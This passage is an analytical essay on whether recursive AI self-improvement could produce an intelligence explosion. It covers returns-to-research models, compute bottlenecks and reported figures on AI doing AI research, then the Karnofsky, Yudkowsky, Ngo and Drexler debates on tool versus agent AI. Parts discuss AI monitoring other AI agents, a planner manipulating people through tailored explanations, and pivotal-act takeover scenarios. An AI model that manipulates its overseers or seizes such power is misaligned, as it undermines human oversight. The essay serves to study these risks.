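As Chalmers recognised, successive improvements can compound or shrink. An AI that repeatedly improves itself will therefore not necessarily become superintelligent. If its first round of self-modification improves its ability by 50% and each later round brings half the previous percentage gain, it levels off at about 2.4 times its starting ability. If it gains a steady 10% per round, it is about 13,800 times as capable after 100 rounds.

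The system with shrinking gains can even look better in a short experiment, because it stays ahead for nine rounds and the other overtakes it only in the tenth. Many of the experiments with self-rewriting agents and self-trained models stopped within ten rounds, so their results could fit either pattern. AI research as a whole has a much longer record, but people did most of the work. Several researchers have used that record to estimate whether the gains would compound if AI did the work instead.

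### A model of automated research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In their first example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers it has found a way to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers. If the second takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

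Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The general version replaces papers with cumulative research effort, R. It relates R to the level of AI software, S, which covers training methods, data, model designs and scaffolds:

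S = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times S doubles when R doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research per month, so R grows at a rate proportional to S:

dR/dt = k × S = k × R^r

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But a workforce that is twice as productive does it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four go like this:

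| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

Even at r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in about 300 days. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of current progress from software, chips and spending combined. The improvement would start from systems that can already replace human researchers, so it could be dangerous even while slowing. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about the first nine months. That can't happen, because there is a limit to how good a program can be on a fixed set of chips, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches it.

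S doubles if the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or if the researchers improve by an equivalent amount. A rapid rise in S could therefore mean an enormous number of researchers of roughly human ability rather than a superintelligence. Those researchers might well go on to build one, but that doesn't follow from the equation.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has accumulated. Eth and Davidson rely most on an estimate for image recognition from the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published relevant papers, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also collected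 estimates for other fields.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is very rough. It is the 28% yearly improvement in the typical kind of algorithm divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States.

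Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4, partly because they adjust the measurements upwards. Improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds, might double r, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Both adjustments are plausible but much less certain than the measurements, and without them the range for image recognition includes values above and below 1.

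Another problem with the measurements is that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress that Epoch credits to researchers may have come from the extra experiments they could run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both inputs. It estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the return at about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a return of 1.07 for the efficiency of AI software, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

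These estimates draw on overlapping data, so they are not independent. They are also close to r = 1, the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress, so a small error can reverse the forecast. At r = 0.9 each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, and at r = 1.1 it takes 6% less time.

### The case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns should stop an intelligence explosion from getting far, because researchers find the easy ideas first. For example, keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a steady rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also points out that computing power and performance grow at very different rates. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength.

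The chip example is weaker than it looks because r already accounts for diminishing returns, so the question is how steep they are. An industry can need many more researchers for each doubling and still have an r far above 1 if its products improve by a much larger factor than its research effort grows. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that r for AI chips was about 5 between 2006 and 2022, though they think this may be somewhat too high because factories also improved through practice. Chips did not set off an explosion because they were not doing the research.

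Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds only the same fixed amount of ability, software could improve a thousandfold while the AI became only moderately more intelligent. Eth and Davidson can reply that the feedback loop depends on how much research gets done, so progress might accelerate anyway. But to conclude that this acceleration would bring superintelligence, they must also assume that a very large amount of research can produce it.

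How soon r falls also matters. Eth and Davidson expect the limits to be far above the level of the first fully automated researchers. They estimate that a human brain performs around 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest training runs in early 2025 were already approaching 100 times that. If the comparison is sound, evolution found a much more efficient way to learn than AI companies have, and there is room for large improvements on the same chips, though the comparison doesn't show how hard those improvements are to find.

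### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers and no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. How serious this shortage would be depends on whether careful thought can make up for a lack of experiments.

Economists measure how well one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute, with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, scarce compute sets a limit on progress that adding researchers cannot raise. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, software progress can explode with a fixed supply of chips only if ideas get easier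 to find as the field advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

One estimate of σ is based on the choices OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, this suggests computing power can take the place of staff.

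On that simple comparison, σ was 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then changed the input to the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. With this input, σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

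The first version makes an explosion possible and the second practically rules it out. The data are too limited to show which is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing, so the number of large experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers it to 0.89.

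Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could check designs for mistakes before running them and stop each experiment as soon as its result is clear. Work on prompts and scaffolds needs little computing power.

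The first of these suggestions helps less if experiments have to scale with the leading model. Whitfill and Wu note that a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for the leading model and for the experiments by the same proportion. If the company then trains a more ambitious model and scales up its experiments to match, it can run no more of them than before. The other suggestions are stronger, though nobody has measured how much they help.

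Some algorithms may also help only when researchers have more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that the efficiency of pre-training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms mostly help bigger training runs, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from new ideas than past progress suggests. However, researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If their supply were fixed, they might find ideas that don't depend on larger scale.

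Training time is another limit. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can build four generations a year, however fast its automated researchers think. It could use efficiency gains to shorten the training runs, but it can't also use the same gains to make the models larger.

### What AI already does at AI companies

The model's equation for R applies only once AI does all the research. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the research AI already does, and Anthropic's are the most detailed.

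*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that the result doesn't mean real training runs became 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all worked on the same task.

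In a second experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model learns less from a weak supervisor's answers than from correct ones, and the agents tried to close that gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

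A third test was of judgment. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

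The test used only moments where the researcher had made a mistake, so a score above half doesn't mean the model has better judgment than the researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments where the researcher had made a good choice, the model's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, though the judge was a version of Claude.

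In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure using Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a general instruction under supervision. Mint reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem and put the solution into use.

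Epoch supplied the scale, but Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would let them check such ratings. The rise since February is too large to dismiss as a matter of definition. But the 26% is a share of the work, and it doesn't show how much faster research became or whether that share includes the parts that matter most.

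### Research questions without a score

In Anthropic's first two experiments, the AI could measure its progress against a fixed score. Much research has no such score, and someone has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of research, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference.

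One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and specialised chips for experiments. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled those the human authors had started with. They made mistakes when those ideas didn't work well. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. With 110 hours left, it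 concluded that no good method existed, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap".

Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism. The reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues had set up for them never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, and never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. So they received a usable signal that the work was not good enough, and didn't know what to do about it. (Kirgis and colleagues add that the reviewer may simply reject everything, since it had no good papers to judge.)

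A second system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the question about tables and failed in much the same way, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and newer models have come out since. Still, the failures were clear, and they fit Anthropic's own view that people remain better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends.

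The disagreement is about how much this matters. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of the progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If very little of it does, the shadow evaluations are weak evidence about the speed of self-improvement.

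### Amdahl's law

When only some steps of a process get faster, the others increasingly determine how long it takes. In computing, this is called Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 60 to write and optimise code, 20 to wait for experiments, 10 to decide what to try, and 10 to review the results. An AI that does the coding 52 times as fast reduces the 60 days to just over one. The project then takes about 41 days, so it is 2.4 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would be 2.5 times as fast. Further improvements in coding can therefore save only about one more day, and a system that can improve only its coding will stop speeding up its own development.

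Human code review has become one of the slow steps at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee did. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

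A company can relieve this bottleneck by letting AI do the reviewing. Anthropic already relies largely on AI to monitor its agents. According to Mint, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. This saves a lot of time, but people then depend on one AI to notice when another makes a mistake or misbehaves.

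The shadow evaluations suggest that research judgment is harder to speed up. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgment, because each person could direct far more work. But Amdahl's law implies that this would produce a single large gain. If people do only the 5% of the work that AI can't, research can become at most 20 times as fast. The gains can continue only if that 5% keeps shrinking.

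Tadepalli turns this into a second condition for an explosion. AI software has to become more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research, and it also has to become capable of more kinds of research task. Efficiency without new capabilities leaves everyone waiting for the tasks that only people can do. New capabilities without efficiency spread the same computing power over more tasks. Each condition has its own return, and both returns have to be above 1:

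- **Efficiency:** each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double the amount of research that the chips can support on the tasks AI can do.
- **Capability:** each doubling has to more than double the ceiling that the remaining human tasks impose.

In this model, people who no longer have to do the automated tasks can partly make up for the bottleneck by putting more effort into the rest. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum speedup is 10 times under Amdahl's law but about 370 times with the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses, although reaching 370 would take unlimited computing power.

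Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, based mainly on how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, as given above, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When the simulations allow for the uncertainty in each number, 49% of them produce an explosion. That figure leaves out two of the obstacles already discussed, because the model covers only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments or for training new models.

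Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some kinds of research much more than others, which they think could produce growth spurts that later fade. For example, if a piece of software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no AI can more than double its speed on that chip. Code optimisations are also easy to test, so AI is likely to exhaust these gains first. On a small scale, ELITE and the other self-rewriting agents also made most of their improvement early.

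### Whether progress is already accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so research productivity has to double every 4.5 points, or rise roughly 15% per point, for progress to keep its pace.

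Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, the company's researchers estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as without it. That is a gain of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. The true figure is probably below 9%, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each point is growing, so the average for the whole period may understate how strong the loop is now.

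Tests from outside the company also suggest that progress has sped up. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes about half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every four. Over a year, that would be growth of about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate and eightfold at the later one.

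This is stronger evidence than a survey or a count of lines of code, because it measures the models that the research produced. But it mainly measures capability, and Tadepalli found that the largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI software becomes more efficient. When simulations were ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth ended in an explosion, while 85% in the fastest fifth did. Estimates of the actual speed differ by about a factor of ten.

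Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep getting faster without more people or chips, but the leading companies have been adding both quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. We can't tell from the length of tasks how much of the improvement came from AI doing research and how much from people, chips and data. A one-time gain from introducing AI agents could also look like self-sustaining acceleration for a while.

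### What this implies for a much weaker system

All of this evidence comes from companies with the best models, thousands of expert staff and enormous numbers of chips. A high r at such a company wouldn't mean that a weak system could start the same process, because the equation assumes that AI already does all the research. If a fixed number of people do it instead, better software doesn't produce more research, and at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 78% longer than the last. With full automation, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last.

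A weak AI that helps people falls between these cases, but much closer to the first. If it provides 5% of the research effort, doubling its productivity raises the total by only 5%. It may even slow people down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, even though the tools used some of the best models of the time. They also think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the feedback seems to get stronger as systems become more capable, as one would expect if there is a starting threshold.

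Running many copies of a weak system wouldn't necessarily help. Tadepalli points out that in the simplest growth models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his own model, an AI either can or can't do each task. If even a small share of the necessary tasks is beyond it and no people are available to do them, research output is zero, however many copies are running.

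That is too strict for some tasks, because quick tests can make up for poor judgment. Claude Opus 4 fell short of a skilled human's result on Anthropic's optimisation task but still made the code 3 times as fast, since it could run and time every attempt. A weak system could make similar progress wherever it has a fast and exact test. It would have much more trouble with new training methods, where each test requires a training run. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small training runs also gain the least from better algorithms.

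## Whether narrow tools can do the work of a general system

Until the 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Drug companies looked for compounds that reduce acid and found good ones, but the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking them. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, later showed that these bacteria caused most ulcers and that antibiotics could cure them.

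If drug companies had owned a perfect narrow AI for designing acid-reducing compounds, they would have sold better ulcer pills based on the same mistaken theory. To find the cure, someone had to take an odd observation seriously, connect it with a disease that few people studied as an infection, and doubt the goal everyone else was pursuing. Researchers then had to carry out years of planned work, which included growing the bacteria, infecting a healthy person (Marshall drank a culture himself) and testing antibiotics on patients.

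Hard problems rarely come divided into well-defined tasks. Someone has to choose the subproblems, apply findings from one field to another, notice when the question is wrong, and carry out a plan over many steps. A system that could do all this in whatever fields the problem involved would be general, even if its developer sold it as a tool for ulcer research.

This argument shows that narrow systems can't solve such problems alone. But Warren and Marshall were people, and a team of scientists using narrow tools already has general ability. The claim that narrow tools aren't enough holds only if the scientists using them also fall short. The problem might be too complicated for any human team to divide up sensibly, or the scientists might work so slowly that better tools make little difference.

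### What AlphaFold solved

The best example of what a narrow system can do is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a protein-prediction contest in 2020. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, usually within minutes or hours.

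Predicting a protein's structure suited a narrow system unusually well. The input is a string of letters and the output is a set of positions for atoms, so what counts as an answer is already defined. Laboratories had been depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. AlphaFold compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

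The contest, CASP, tested predictions in a way that was hard to game. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and entrants have predicted the structures from the proteins' sequences. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's error was almost three times as large.

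A drug project has to get through several other steps:

1. Choose a protein to target, based on evidence that changing its activity would help patients.
2. Find the protein's shape.
3. Find a compound that binds to it, and improve the compound.
4. Check in cells and animals that the compound has the intended effect, reaches the right tissue and isn't too toxic.
5. Test it in people.

AlphaFold 2 does the second step, and AlphaFold 3 also helps with the third. Neither can establish that the protein was worth targeting. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, mostly because they don't work well enough or do too much harm, and an accurate structure prevents neither. If a project takes twelve years and finding the structure takes one of them, instant structures save at most a year. (They may save more indirectly, because biologists who can look up almost any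 protein's shape may choose better targets.)

Scientists could try to turn the other steps into problems like the one AlphaFold solved. A program that predicts toxicity, for example, would also have a clear input, the structure of a compound. But its output is harder to define, because harm depends on the dose, the patient and the length of treatment. There is also no public archive of toxicity measurements comparable to the 170,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Success with protein shapes is therefore weak evidence that narrow systems will soon succeed at the other steps.

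### Leaving the actions to people

The debate about tool AI concerns limits on an AI's autonomy rather than on its range of abilities. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can be completely general, as long as people decide what to do with its answers. If such a tool is as capable as an agent, scientists could have the general ability that hard problems require without letting an AI act on its own.

Karnofsky argued that restricting an AI to giving advice should have few drawbacks, because programmers can usually replace "carry out the best option" with "display the best option" and change nothing else. Some critics objected that scoring options well requires new data, and that collecting data is already an action. He answered that a tool can work with the data it has and report what other data would be useful. People could later let it collect some kinds of data unsupervised, after seeing those steps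 work as intended. He also expected that any AI able to improve itself substantially would already be very useful as an adviser.

Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied the same year. He imagined a planner that prints a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People couldn't check its explanation, because they couldn't even confirm that the protein would fold as described. Programmers might then require plans that people can understand. But a system that chooses its explanations by how people will respond to them has taken a first step towards manipulating them.

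He also doubted that scoring options is the hard part. Anyone can score a solution to a Rubik's Cube by counting the moves, but researchers took about 30 years to prove that 20 moves are always enough, and they did it by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new programs. A planner that finds answers people can't find must be able to do original research like this, whether or not it carries out its own plans.

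Part of the cancer example is out of date. A structure predictor can now independently check whether a protein sequence proposed by another system is likely to fold as claimed, though not whether the protein would cure anyone. So narrow tools can evidently make a more general system's advice easier to verify, at least for the steps where a good tool exists.

### Whether agents will replace tools

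Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents even if the tools are safer, because people mostly want results rather than advice, and because human overseers become a burden as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

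Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a compound works. Each test covers one dose, and every dose above the lowest effective one also works. If it has to choose all its tests in advance, the laboratory must test nearly every dose. But if it can choose each test after seeing the previous result, it can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining doses each time, and finish in about ten tests.

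A system that chooses its own tests needs far fewer of them, but it has to wait for each result before choosing the next. If each test takes a month and the laboratory can run any number at once, running the thousand tests together takes one month, while running the ten one after another takes ten months. So the advantage Gwern describes is greatest when tests are expensive but quick.

In theory, the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. Chess programs could learn this from millions of games with exact results. Medical research produces far fewer results, and more slowly, so human judgment may stay useful there for much longer.

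Even if Gwern is right, narrow systems could still outcompete general ones, because his argument gives people a reason to let AI systems act but not a reason to make them general. AlphaZero chooses its own moves but is useless outside board games. A laboratory robot that picks the next dose by halving the range is a very limited agent. Karnofsky had also considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He thought this called for security measures against reckless developers, and didn't take it as a sign that tools couldn't do the work.

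### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether general ability has to belong to a single system. He noted that researchers had usually pictured superintelligence as a rational agent with goals, a picture borrowed from an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking instead about a collection of services, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking another service's work, with limited time and resources. The collection is comprehensive because one of the services develops new ones, so people can order a new service when no existing one can do what they need.

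Human organisations already work somewhat like this. No single person knows how to build a whole airliner, but thousands of specialists working together build them every year. If specialists can do that, the narrowness of each AI service doesn't limit what all of them can do together.

But an airliner manufacturer also employs people who decide what the specialists should work on. In the ulcer case, every service Warren and Marshall needed already existed, since laboratories could grow bacteria, pharmacies sold antibiotics and hospitals could run trials. But nobody had requested these services in the right order. If people decide which services to request and when, progress depends on their judgment and speed. A service that made those decisions for any problem would itself be a general system.

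Drexler can answer that planning can be a bounded task too. A service might draw up a plan for one project by Friday and submit it to a committee, with no goals beyond that deadline. Such limits could well make a general planner safer, but they wouldn't make it a narrow tool. They also wouldn't rule out self-improvement, since some services could do AI research.

Since 2019, AI has only partly followed the pattern Drexler described. People mostly give AI systems bounded jobs, as he expected, but the same general language model often translates, summarises and programs. Developers found that training one general model was often easier than building a separate system for each job, and that the model could apply what it learned from one job to another.

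### The 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could find plans for very hard problems without the general planning ability that would make it dangerous. Ngo suggested an AI that writes plans for people to read and never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from the search for a plan. To find one, the AI has to pick out, from a vast number of possible actions, those that would produce a particular result in a complicated world. Someone could connect such a planner to machinery with a single command. People would also connect it to the world by following a plan they didn't fully understand.

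Ngo then proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical.

He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars superbly but can't drive blue ones. The skills overlap so much that training for one produces the other. He suspected that designing advanced nanotechnology and outwitting people overlap in a similar way, because both involve solving many different subproblems, and a few general methods are easier for training to find than a separate solution to each. He didn't rule out a narrow nanotechnology designer, but he thought current training methods would be unlikely to produce one first.

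Ngo thought that people overestimate this overlap because the abilities come together in humans. Human brains evolved in a harsh environment where pursuing goals, and often power, was an advantage. Each generation also had to relearn nearly everything, which favoured flexible learners. A network trained to answer scientific questions faces none of these pressures. It might analyse experiments brilliantly for a few hours but lose track of its purpose over a month if its training never rewarded pursuing a goal for that long. Yudkowsky accepted that people can lump abilities together out of ignorance. He said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything that can see can also hear.

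A few weeks later, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argued that AI had succeeded at chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding with systems much less general than people had expected to need. He predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research before this trend ended. He also saw no sharp boundary between memorising patterns and understanding, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to represent them more abstractly, and so gradually builds a model of the world.

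Protein folding partly supports Ngo's view. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 some people had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve it, and he admitted that he couldn't have predicted that a system as limited as AlphaFold 2 would. But he didn't expect a similarly limited system to solve nanotechnology. He said that if designing a molecular factory took no new kind of thinking, a hypothetical "AlphaFold 3" could do it and would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2. The actual AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts molecular structures.

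### Why science is harder to keep narrow than mathematics

The two men agreed that an AI could probably become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming a dangerous planner. Yudkowsky thought science was harder to separate from general ability, partly because people have to judge scientific results, whereas a program can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and, usually, design experiments whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Searching for such an experiment is a kind of planning. An AI that only analysed data collected by others, for example from a particle collider, would fall somewhere between a mathematician and an active scientist.

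Even someone who doesn't share Yudkowsky's fears can use this ordering to predict where narrow tools will do well. AlphaFold is close to the mathematical end, since its developers gave it finished data and a fixed question. The discovery of the cause of ulcers is at the other end. Ngo answered that each of these requirements comes in degrees. An AI that plans experiments may need only a little planning ability to do good science, much less than a chief executive needs to run a company.

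Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed how good at science a narrowly trained AI could get. Ngo expected such systems to do better research than people in the bottom tenth of human intelligence. He argued that it would then be odd for the systems' progress to stop somewhere between those people and Einstein, since all human brains are built in almost the same way. Yudkowsky guessed that the limit lay below even the bottom tenth. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could rearrange scientific sentences, but he thought many published papers did little more than that. Ngo pointed out that this made the disagreement hard to test, because Yudkowsky wouldn't count even a well-reviewed paper by an AI as evidence.

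He also made a point more relevant to medicine, that people will do what AI systems can't, so a system that lacks one essential ability can still be very useful. Yudkowsky agreed that this would happen but expected modest results, mostly existing industries "plus one thing" that AI does better.

In a comment on Ngo's case, Yudkowsky wrote that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI became catastrophic. He wouldn't say the same of an AI that designs nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem. Later developments partly support both men. Developers have turned language models into agents by running them in a loop, which is close to the short step that Yudkowsky described. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave such agents six days of open-ended research, the agents handled changes of direction badly,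 much as Ngo would have expected of systems with little training in long projects.

### Weak enough to be safe, strong enough to matter

In 2022 Yudkowsky went further, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* is a revised version of that list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the organisation that Karnofsky criticised. Yudkowsky argued that the first developers of very powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. He calls this a pivotal act. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take.

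He claims that an AI that is safe because it is weak would be too weak to perform a pivotal act, such as stopping all other AI developers. People can't do this now because the other developers are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. They would need a system that can work out things people can't, and they couldn't rely on its weakness for safety. They also couldn't train it narrowly for the job. A program can learn Go from millions of games, but nobody can make a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so the system would have to apply its abilities far outside its training.

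In 2021 Ngo suggested less drastic acts. One was monitoring AI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together without each suspecting the other of secretly racing ahead. Another was producing evidence of the danger convincing enough to make leaders slow AI down. Narrow AI might help with both. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to consider them too weak, and Yudkowsky did think that a ban would take cooperation on the scale of a world war. But Yudkowsky softened this view a little after Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain.

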